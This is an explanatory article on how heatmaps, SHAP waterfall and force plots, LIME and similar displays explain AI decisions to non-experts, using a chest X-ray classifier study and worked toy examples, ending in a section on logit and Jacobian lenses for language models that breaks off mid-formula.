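# Visual explanations of AI decisions for people who are not AI experts

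## What a visual explanation is and who reads it

A visual explanation is a picture, chart or diagram meant to show why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. Developers make them because many AI systems reach their outputs through millions of small calculations that nobody can follow by reading them. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes the heatmap, a layer of colour over a scan or photograph, as the most common explanation in image-based tools for clinical decisions. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes written text. Many readers of visual explanations are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, though they may be experts in medicine, engineering or law.

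A hospital might use AI to screen chest X-rays. The system marks one X-ray as suspicious for a lung nodule and lays a red patch over part of the right lung. The radiologist and the patient both see the patch, and a regulator saw similar ones when deciding whether to approve the product. The patch shows which pixels contributed most to the system's output, according to some method of calculation, whether or not that output is right. All three readers could easily take it to mean "the disease is here".

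Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how much those two readings can differ. They trained two image classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per classifier. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms, depending on the site and the classifier. The heatmaps for false alarms were usually as anatomically sensible as those for correct flags.

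### From pixels to a score

A model is a procedure, fitted to data, that turns an input into an output. Here the input is an X-ray and the output is a number for each possible disease. Features are the pieces of the input that the model uses. For an image, these are the pixels. A model that predicts heart disease from a patient's record might use age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

A neural network is a model built from layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes new numbers to the next layer. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. People call such a model a black box because nobody writes a rule for recognising a nodule or can simply read one from the weights afterwards.

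For example, DenseNet-121, one of the two classifiers in the X-ray study, takes in a greyscale image of 320 by 320 pixels, or 102,400 brightness values. Many layers of processing turn these values into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell contains 1,024 numbers that represent, roughly, how strongly certain learned patterns appear in that part of the image. The network averages each of the 1,024 numbers across the grid, and a final layer combines the averages into 14 prediction scores, one for each finding.

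A standard formula converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. This value looks like a probability, but it is one only if it matches how often the disease is present. For example, about seven in ten of the cases that score 0.7 should have the disease. Somebody must also choose a threshold above which the system reports the finding. Chapagai and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed cases, using X-rays they had held back from training.

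The red patch comes from an attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output under a stated method. An attribution drawn over an image as a heatmap is called a saliency map. The method has to be stated because different methods can give different results. When the researchers applied three methods to DenseNet-121, one agreed only weakly with the other two on how much of the attribution fell on the chest.

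### One output or the whole model

The patch is a local explanation because it concerns one output for one patient. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many inputs, such as a bar chart that ranks the most influential features across ten thousand patients. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (2021) illustrates the difference with physicians, who report both justifying why a particular patient received a diagnosis (local) and describing how the diagnostic process works (global).

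A model may depend heavily on age in general but hardly at all in a particular case, so a global chart is a poor guide to a single patient. Combining local pictures into a global one can also mislead. Chapagai and colleagues summarised each heatmap by dividing the share of attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and holds 93% of the attribution, the ratio is 1.55. Attribution spread evenly over the whole image gives a ratio of 1. For DenseNet-121, the ratio pooled over all flagged findings hardly changed between the training hospital and Stanford. But when each disease was considered separately, the maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford for five of the six findings that could be compared. Pooling hid this change because the two hospitals had different mixes of diseases.

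### Other displays on the same screen

A radiologist's screen may carry several kinds of information about an AI system, and only some of it explains anything.

| Display | In the X-ray example | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Visual explanation | A red patch over the lung | Which parts of the image raised the score |
| Output display | A box around the suspected nodule | Where the system places the finding |
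| Confidence display | "87%" beside the finding | How strongly the score favours the finding |
| Documentation | A data sheet supplied with the product | How the developer trained and tested the system, and how often it errs |

Even researchers mix up the first two. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate several displays on a scale from 1 to 5. For understandability, a box scored 3.67 and a heatmap 2.73, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation. The study counts both as explanations, but a box mostly restates the diagnosis and adds a location, which may be much of why people find it easy to understand. It directs the radiologist to a region without showing what in the region led to the diagnosis.

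Whether a box is an answer or an explanation depends on where it came from, and the two can look identical on screen. A detector trained on boxes that radiologists drew produces a box as its answer. Software can also draw a box around the hottest part of a saliency map, and that box is a simplified explanation.

Confidence displays give different information from heatmaps, and in the X-ray study confidence was better for catching errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence mainly by the distance between a score and its threshold. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping every flag (64.8% false against 63.6%). Confidence was still only a modest guide, and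 a high percentage doesn't explain a diagnosis. Readers can also mistake the colour of a heatmap for confidence. Software commonly rescales the colours for each image, so the deepest red marks the most influential spot in that image, even if the score is weak.

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which define transparency as the degree to which people receive appropriate information about a device. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. An explanation is therefore one part of transparency, and a device may not provide one. Much of the rest is documentation about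 the product as a whole, such as a description of the training data and of the patient groups that the data represent poorly.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, use the word "explainability" for all of this. They criticise existing methods for focusing on model outputs and neglecting the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality checks. The criticism is sound as a claim about what readers need. It is also a reason to use separate names, because a radiologist cannot tell from a red patch that the training data contained few children.

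### From the model to a decision

To explain a model's calculation, software computes a quantity, such as an attribution, and draws it. A person then reads the drawing and uses it to make a decision. Each of these four steps can go wrong independently of the others.

The computed quantity should match what the model did, a property called faithfulness. The drawing should be legible, meaning that the eye can pick out its parts. Labarta and colleagues separate legibility from the mental work that follows in their model of reading, and give pale yellow on white as an example of poor legibility. Comprehension is the reader's ability to say correctly what the picture shows about the model and what it leaves open. The final aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

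Suppose a model flags a collapsed lung because it has learned to detect the plastic drain that doctors insert to treat one. A faithful attribution puts its largest values on the drain. If the software draws those values in pale yellow over a bright part of the X-ray, nobody sees them. Strong red is visible, but the drain lies across the lung, so a radiologist may mistake the red for the site of the disease. A colleague who knows the method understands that the model reacted to the treatment. She can still make the wrong decision, either by accepting the flag because she is short of time or by dismissing it when this patient's lung has collapsed again.

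Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks sensible to a person, is separate from all of these. In the example, a map that lit up the edge of the collapsed lung would be plausible but would misrepresent the model. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), radiographers who interpret X-rays professionally disagreed with the AI's heatmap 45.8% of the time. This percentage measures plausibility but does not show why they disagreed. Some maps may have been unfaithful, the model may sometimes have responded to the wrong area, and the radiographers may sometimes have missed something.

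Studies tend to cover only part of the chain. Chapagai and colleagues tested the first step but ran no study with readers. They replaced the trained weights in the final part of each network with random ones, and the new heatmaps looked almost nothing like the originals. This shows that the originals depended on what the networks had learned, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from enough to prove it.

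Wagner and Schlippe showed participants one correct and one false diagnosis with each type of display. Across all the displays, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Participants also rated how understandable each display was, but these ratings are weak evidence of comprehension, since a person can find a picture clear and still misread it. It is therefore unclear whether those who trusted a false diagnosis misread the display or read it correctly and still made the wrong decision.

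### The question each reader brings

A patient wants to know how likely they are to have the disease, what the next test is and what treatments are possible. A red patch shows none of these. At the error rates in the X-ray study, the most useful fact for many patients would be that the flag could easily be a false alarm. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants at a British workshop in 2025 thought most patients want a readable account of how a decision about their health was made, with little technical detail.

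The radiologist is an industry specialist, a professional who uses an AI system's output in their own trade, as a factory quality inspector might. Industry specialists have to decide whether to accept the output in each case, and seeing which areas of an image influenced it gives them only part of what they need. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), 26 medical experts looked at heatmaps for pneumonia and COVID-19. They wanted more detail on why the system had treated certain areas as significant, and they were neutral on whether the heatmaps had improved their trust.

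Paterakis and colleagues describe the same gap in other industries. Engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a reason. Decision-makers then ask why one variable matters more than another, or how the prediction would change if they intervened. An attribution does not settle these questions, because a feature such as the chest drain can raise a model's score without causing the outcome the model predicts.

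A regulator needs to know whether a product is safe across all its uses. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers to describe who will use a device, in what setting and at what point in the clinical workflow. It also recommends evaluating performance across subgroups of the intended patients. The draft includes image overlays as an example of a feature that users can switch on or off and that manufacturers should describe.

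A collection of red patches would be a poor basis for the regulator's judgement, even if every patch were faithful, because a system that draws a patch only when it flags a finding shows no patches for the patients it misses. DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) at its training hospital and fewer than 1% at Stanford. Its scores at Stanford still ranked patients with oedema above most patients without it, but the threshold from the training hospital did not suit Stanford.

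## How heatmaps and contribution charts are made

An attribution shows how much each feature contributed to a model's output compared with an alternative. For example, to calculate how much a patient's age contributed to a predicted risk, software needs to estimate what the model would have predicted without the age. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so attribution methods change the feature slightly, cover it up or replace it with values from other people. Their results can differ because each method tests a different change.

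Software then displays the numbers, usually as a saliency map for an image and as a bar chart for data in a table, with one bar for each feature, such as age or smoking.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly a score changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 2.000 for a lung nodule. Brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 2.003, so the gradient at that pixel is 0.003 divided by 0.01, or 0.3. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the score.

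A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers from the score and calculates every pixel's gradient in one pass, so there is no need to test the pixels one at a time. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) credits Simonyan and colleagues with drawing these gradients as a picture.

These pictures have fine detail but can be hard to interpret. One variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. According to Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, its maps mostly highlight the edges of important features. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" looked almost the same.

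Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes. Once a large white nodule has pushed part of the network to its limit, brightening the nodule a little more barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the nodule produced the score. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, addresses this by averaging the gradients along a gradual path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image. The result depends on the choice of reference image.

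### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods make a larger change and run the model again. In occlusion, which Selvaraju and colleagues trace to Zeiler and Fergus, the software covers one square of the image and records how far the score falls. If covering a square over the upper right lung lowers the nodule score from 2.0 to 1.2, that square gets 0.8. If covering a square over a shoulder lowers the score only to 1.98, that square gets 0.02.

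This method is easy to follow but slow. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 320-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 1,369 runs of the network. The developer also has to choose what to cover the square with. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over the lung could resemble a pocket of air. Covering one square at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two nodules is enough for a high score, covering one leaves the score high, so both nodules get numbers near zero.

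LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides many parts of the input in random combinations. For images, a separate program first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME replaces each hidden superpixel with an average of the surrounding pixels, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It then fits a simple formula, with one weight per superpixel, to the classifier's scores for the altered pictures and highlights the superpixels with the largest weights. The crisp outlines of the highlighted pieces come from the program that divided the picture, not from the classifier.

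### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a grid deep inside the network instead of on the pixels. DenseNet-121, the X-ray classifier described earlier, has 1,024 internal maps on this 10 by 10 grid, one for each learned pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last layer that still keeps track of position because they expect it to best balance capturing complex patterns with locating them precisely.

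Somebody first picks the class to explain, such as "nodule". The software then does the following:

1. It calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every internal map.
2. It averages the gradients over each map. The average becomes that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
4. It sets negative cells to zero.

In symbols:

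$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Here $y$ is the class score before it is converted to a probability, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, $\alpha_k$ is the weight of map $k$, and $L$ is the finished map.

Take a toy network with two internal maps of two by two cells and weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

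| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 | −0.2 × map 2 | Sum | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last step erases all the evidence against the class. The top right cell counted against the class by 0.6, more than the top left cell counted in its favour. In the final map, the top right cell has the same value as a cell where the network found nothing relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. This is a good reason when a picture shows a cat next to a dog, but a radiologist may well want to know what counted against a diagnosis.

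Selvaraju and colleagues describe a second version that recovers the erased evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the toy example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the final map has 0.6 in the top right cell, 0.2 in the bottom left and zero elsewhere.

DenseNet-121 ends by averaging each map and combining the averages in a final layer. In networks that end this way, the cells add up to the class score, apart from a constant, before the negative ones are set to zero. In the toy example, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 0.7. Setting the negative cells to zero raises it to 1.5, so the picture shows about twice as much support as the score contains.

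Averaging the gradients can also lose information. It loses nothing in DenseNet-121's final grid, where the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, but in other networks the gradient can vary. If the gradients for map 1 were 0.8 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.4 in the bottom row, their average would still be 0.5, as in the table, and the bottom right cell would come out twice as strong as the top left. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, which would give 0.8 in both cells. It is one of 12 related methods in pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the guide to a software package for drawing such maps.

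### From a grid to a red patch

Each cell of a 10 by 10 map covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the X-ray. The software enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gradually blends the values of neighbouring cells between their centres. In the toy example, the centre of the enlarged picture gets 0.375, the average of 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, although no cell had that value. This blending produces the smooth, rounded edge of a typical red patch, so a radiologist who takes it for the edge of a nodule is assuming more precision than the map has.

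To colour a heatmap, the open-source image-analysis toolbox aitlas first sets negative cells to zero. It then subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the new highest value, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. Finally, it applies the JET colour scale, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and mixes the colours with the original image in equal parts. PyHealth, a toolkit for health-care AI, rescales its maps in the same way and uses the same default colours.

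Rescaling hides how strong the evidence was. If both weights in the toy example were ten times smaller, the final map would contain 0.05 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 and 1, but the rescaled picture would be the same, with the bottom right cell in full red. Rescaling can also exaggerate differences. Four cells with the values 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00 become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so nearly uniform evidence appears as a strong contrast between the lowest and highest cells.

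The meaning of red and blue can vary between heatmaps. In the aitlas code, the developer has to specify whether the image stores its colours in red-green-blue order or the reverse, and the wrong choice swaps red and blue. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, strong support is red in some panels and blue in others.

### Dividing a prediction among features

A patient record has far fewer features than an image, and each has a name, so it is practical to work out how much each one contributed to the prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, does this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players, and the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for a reference population as the winnings.

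Suppose a model predicts the risk of heart disease using only age and smoking. It predicts 34% for a patient who smokes, and its average prediction for the reference population is 10%. To measure the effect of the patient's age alone, the software gives that age to everyone in the reference population, leaves their smoking habits as they are, and averages the new predictions, which gives 20%. Doing the same with the patient's smoking gives 14%.

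Age therefore adds 10 percentage points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 20 points if smoking is already included (from 14% to 34%). The order matters because age and smoking reinforce each other in this model. Shapley's solution averages over all possible orders. Age gets (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points, and smoking gets (4 + 14) / 2 = 9 points. Together with the starting 10%, these add up to 34%.

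The general formula for feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $f(S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ have the patient's values. The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. With two features, this share is always one half.

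Two features require four predictions, but 20 features require more than a million, each an average over the reference population. Software therefore uses faster methods. Tree SHAP quickly calculates exact values for models built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. Kernel SHAP works for any model but only estimates the values. Like LIME, it tries a sample of feature combinations and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, but it weights the combinations so that the result matches Shapley's formula.

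Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley's formula meets three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, that feature's contribution must not fall. The proof starts from a given method of filling in missing features, so it doesn't settle which population the patient should be compared with, and that choice can reverse what a chart shows.

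| | General reference population | Older reference population |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 10% | 22% |
| With the patient's age | 20% | 20% |
| With the patient's smoking | 14% | 36% |
| With both | 34% | 34% |
| Contribution of age | +15 points | −2 points |
| Contribution of smoking | +9 points | +14 points |

With the older population, age gets ((20 − 22) + (34 − 36)) / 2 = −2 points. Age was the main reason for the patient's risk and now counts slightly in the patient's favour, although the model, the patient and the prediction have not changed. Both charts are correct. The first explains why this patient's risk is higher than that of people in general, and the second explains why it is higher than that of older people, a group in which the patient is slightly young.

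Lundberg and Lee show that when a model is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's contribution equals its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference population's average. If every year of age adds 0.5 points of risk, a 60-year-old's age contributes +10 points when the population's average age is 40, and −2 points when it is 64.

The chart's maker must also choose how to handle features that tend to occur together. Giving the patient's age to everyone in the reference population can create impossible people, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. The alternative is to average only over people who really share the patient's known values, which is how Lundberg and Lee define SHAP before introducing the simpler approach as an approximation. But this can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses smoking and ignores coughing, but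 people who cough smoke more often. The average prediction is 10% for everyone, 12% for people who cough and 14% for smokers, with or without a cough. Averaging over real people gives a coughing smoker 3 percentage points for smoking and 1 for the cough. Mixing values freely gives 4 points for smoking and none for the cough. Mixing values freely describes the model's calculation better, while averaging over real people also reflects what a cough suggests about smoking.

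### Waterfall and force plots

A waterfall plot displays SHAP values as steps from the average prediction to the patient's prediction. With the general reference population, the lowest bar, for smoking, runs from 10% to 19%, and the bar above it, for age, runs from 19% to 34%. Both are red because they raise the prediction. With the older population, a blue bar for age runs back from 22% to 20%, and a red bar for smoking then runs from 20% to 34%.

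The largest contribution always goes at the top. By default, the SHAP package shows no more than ten rows and merges the smallest contributions into the last one. In the example on SHAP's *waterfall plot* page, that row combines three features. A merged row can hide opposing contributions, since two features that contribute +3 and −3 points add up to zero.

A force plot puts the same numbers on one line. Red sections push from the left towards the prediction, blue sections push from the right, and the largest sections lie closest to the point where the colours meet. The plot is compact, but small sections may have no label, because the SHAP package names only the features whose contribution passes a threshold that the developer can change.

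The numbers on these charts may not be percentages. For XGBoost classifiers, a common type of tree model, SHAP measures contributions in log-odds by default. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −2.2. A bar of +1 therefore raises one patient's probability from 10% to 23%, but another's from 50% to 73%. A force plot can show probabilities on its axis instead of log-odds, but this changes only the labels, so equal lengths still stand for unequal changes in probability.

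Even within the SHAP package, the same colour can mean different things. In a waterfall plot, red means that a feature raised the output. In a beeswarm plot, which gives an overview of a whole dataset, each dot is one case and red means that the feature's value was high, so a red dot for exercise could lie on the side that lowers the risk. In shapviz, a package for the statistics language R, the same waterfall plot is yellow and purple by default.

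### LIME, ELI5, Anchors and ceteris-paribus profiles

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared 26 charts from 20 tools and classified them by 27 yes-or-no design properties, such as whether colour shows the direction of a feature's effect. They then chose six charts, including the two SHAP plots, for a study with readers. Because the tools calculate and rank the importance of features differently, they gave all six charts the same ranking and contribution values. Outside such a study, two tools can produce different numbers, as well as different charts, for the same patient.

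For data in a table, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the original, and draws the weights as bars to the left and right of a centre line. It also groups values into ranges, so a bar may stand for "age between 55 and 65" rather than the patient's exact age. Lundberg and Lee note that with LIME's usual settings, the contributions may not add up to the prediction. Because the altered copies are random, LIME can also explain the same prediction differently on different runs. *TRACE* (2026) describes this problem as built into the approach. The developer can keep the chart the same by fixing the random numbers, but this only hides the variation.

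ELI5, a Python package, prints a table with the largest positive contributions at the top in deep green and the largest negative ones at the bottom in deep red. For tree models, it follows the patient's path through each tree and records how each question changed the prediction. The contributions add up to a score that is not directly a probability. Red marks a negative contribution in ELI5 but a positive one in SHAP, so a nurse who has learned one chart could easily misread the other.

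Anchors gives a rule instead of contributions. For the patient above, the rule might be, "If the person smokes and is over 55, the model predicts high risk in 95% of similar cases." The 95% is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of cases to which the rule applies. Kaufman and colleagues note that the display also includes examples that satisfy or break the rule. The patient can see from the rule which facts were enough for the prediction, but not how much each one mattered.

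A ceteris-paribus profile ("other things being equal") shows what the model would predict if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Each feature has its own small graph, with a line for age and a pair of bars for smoking. If 30% of people in both reference populations smoke, the average of 20% at the patient's age implies that the model predicts 14% for a non-smoker of that age, because 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 14 = 20. The profile would then show 34% for a smoker and 14% for a non-smoker, a difference of 20 points, while the SHAP charts gave smoking 9 or 14 points. The profile needs no reference population and is closer to what patients tend to ask, but it only shows how the model's output would change, not what would happen to a person who gave up smoking.

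### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017 and are still used regularly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, a 2025 survey, reports that Grad-CAM and its variants dominate explanations of X-rays and similar images. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) names Grad-CAM and LIME as the most widely used methods in medical imaging. Such statements often rest on a general impression of the literature, but *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) gives counts for brain imaging, drawn from two earlier reviews of medical and biomedical imaging in general. Grad-CAM and its close relatives ranked first in both reviews, with 23 and 9 uses.

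Researchers also use Grad-CAM on types of network it was not designed for. *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) applied it to five networks, including a Swin Transformer, a newer design that divides an image into small patches and compares them with one another. The study also used LIME, SHAP and a method called XRAI.

For data in tables, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (removing one feature at a time), partly because they are widely used. For text, eight of the 15 specialists in language software interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentioned SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Fifteen people are too few to rank the methods, but their answers match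 what the other papers report.

Most developers install a package rather than program these methods themselves, and they often keep its default settings. The SHAP package reached version 0.54.1 in October 2026. *ExplainBench* (2025) lists ELI5, InterpretML and Alibi among the most widely used packages. *Interpreto* (2025) describes Captum as a broad collection of attribution methods for PyTorch, a common system for building neural networks.

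### Choices behind the finished picture

Anyone who makes a visual explanation has to decide at least eight things or accept the defaults. Most of these choices can't be seen in the finished picture.

| Choice | What it can change | What appears on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The numbers themselves | Nothing, unless the product adds a label |
| Layer (for Grad-CAM) | How coarse the map is and which patterns it covers | Nothing |
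| Target class | Which finding the red areas support | Nothing on the heatmap itself |
| Reference | The size and even the sign of a contribution | On SHAP charts, an average value without the population behind it |
| Units | Whether a bar means percentage points or log-odds | Numbers, but not necessarily their unit |
| Treatment of correlated features | Whether an unused feature can get credit | Nothing |
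| Colour scale | How strong the evidence looks | Colours, without the values behind them |
| Cut-off | Which evidence disappears | A merged row on a waterfall plot, nothing on a heatmap |

Heatmaps give the reader the least explanation. The overlay function in aitlas produces only the blended image, so a product developer has to add any colour key, class name or note of the method separately.

Leaving the class name off a heatmap is a particular problem because the map depends on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering system a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what colour it was. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. If the developer does not choose a class, pytorch-grad-cam produces a map for the one with the highest score. An X-ray classifier may flag several findings at once, so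 without the class name, a radiologist who is worried about a nodule could be looking at the map for an enlarged heart.

The package's guide suggests a layer for each common type of network, and says that developers who are unsure which to use can average the maps from several. It also offers two kinds of smoothing under a heading about getting "nice looking" maps. One averages the maps from six versions of the image, made by flipping it and varying its brightness. This centres the warm area better on the object and makes the map more plausible to readers, who cannot tell that it has been smoothed.

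Cut-offs matter most when a product replaces the heatmap with a box. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes by keeping every pixel above 15% of the map's highest value and enclosing the largest connected area. With this method, if an X-ray's heatmap has a large warm area in one lung and a smaller one in the other, the smaller one gets no box. A higher cut-off would shrink the box around the larger area.

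Of the choices in the worked example, the SHAP reference has the largest consequences, and it can be set by default. An older copy of the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random cases as reference data for tree models. If the developer supplies none, the software uses the number of training cases that followed each branch of the trees, so the patient is compared with whoever was in the training data. If the developer does supply reference data, the package may use only a sample of it. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the package has recorded a message when this happens since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026. The message goes to the developer's log and does not appear on the patient's chart.

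## How pictures of a language model's internal steps are made

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. An attribution method can give each word of the prompt a number, just as it does for the pixels of an X-ray, and software can then colour the words to make a heatmap. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model continues with "Austin". The heatmap would probably highlight "capital" and "Dallas". But it can only colour words in the prompt, and "Texas" isn't one of them, so it can't show whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

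Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a language model's intermediate steps by reading its internal states, or by changing them and observing the effect. Their pictures are mostly grids of words, line plots and network diagrams.

### Tokens, layers and internal states

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a background in machine learning use two of these methods. The paper starts its explanation of language models with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last being "um".

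The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an internal state, or activation, and a token's successive states form its residual stream. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and a second component then processes each token separately.

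After the last layer, a step called unembedding scores every token in the model's vocabulary on how well it fits as the next token. The model does this at every position, so it predicts what follows "The" as well as what follows the whole prompt. To write a longer answer, a chat program adds the new token to the text and runs the model again. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has 126 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 1,260 internal states, and people can't interpret any of them by reading the raw numbers.

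### The logit lens

In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed on the forum LessWrong that the unembedding step could run at every layer instead of only the last. This is the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$, and "norm" rescales it. $W_U$ holds a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

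A toy example has a state of two numbers, (1, 2), and a vocabulary of three words. "Paris" has the weights (2, 0), "Rome" has (0, 2) and "the" has (1, 1). Without the rescaling, the scores are 2, 4 and 3, which softmax converts to 9%, 67% and 24%. The state therefore reads as "Rome".

Researchers usually draw the results as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each cell shows the most probable word, and its shade shows the probability or a similar number. Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the state for "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The cell shows only "France", so a user has to click on it to see "Paris".

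A word in a cell may not affect the answer. Later layers may overwrite it, and the model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list. The lens also reads every layer as if it stored concepts in the same way as the last one. If later layers in the toy network swap the two numbers, the state ends as (2, 1) and the model answers "Paris", although the lens read "Rome" at an earlier layer. In real models, readings from early layers are unreliable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites earlier work in which the method failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

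### Fitted lenses

A fitted lens corrects for the remaining layers. The older kind, the tuned lens, learns a conversion for each layer that makes the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. This tends to hide intermediate steps. On the Dallas prompt, a tuned lens could show "Austin" at a layer where the state mainly represents Texas, because "Austin" better predicts the final output.

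Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A verbalizable representation is, roughly, something in an internal state that the model could go on to put into words. To find it, the software measures how a small change in each number of a state alters each number of the final state. These gradients form a table, the Jacobian, which the software averages over many texts and positions:

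$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]\qquad\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

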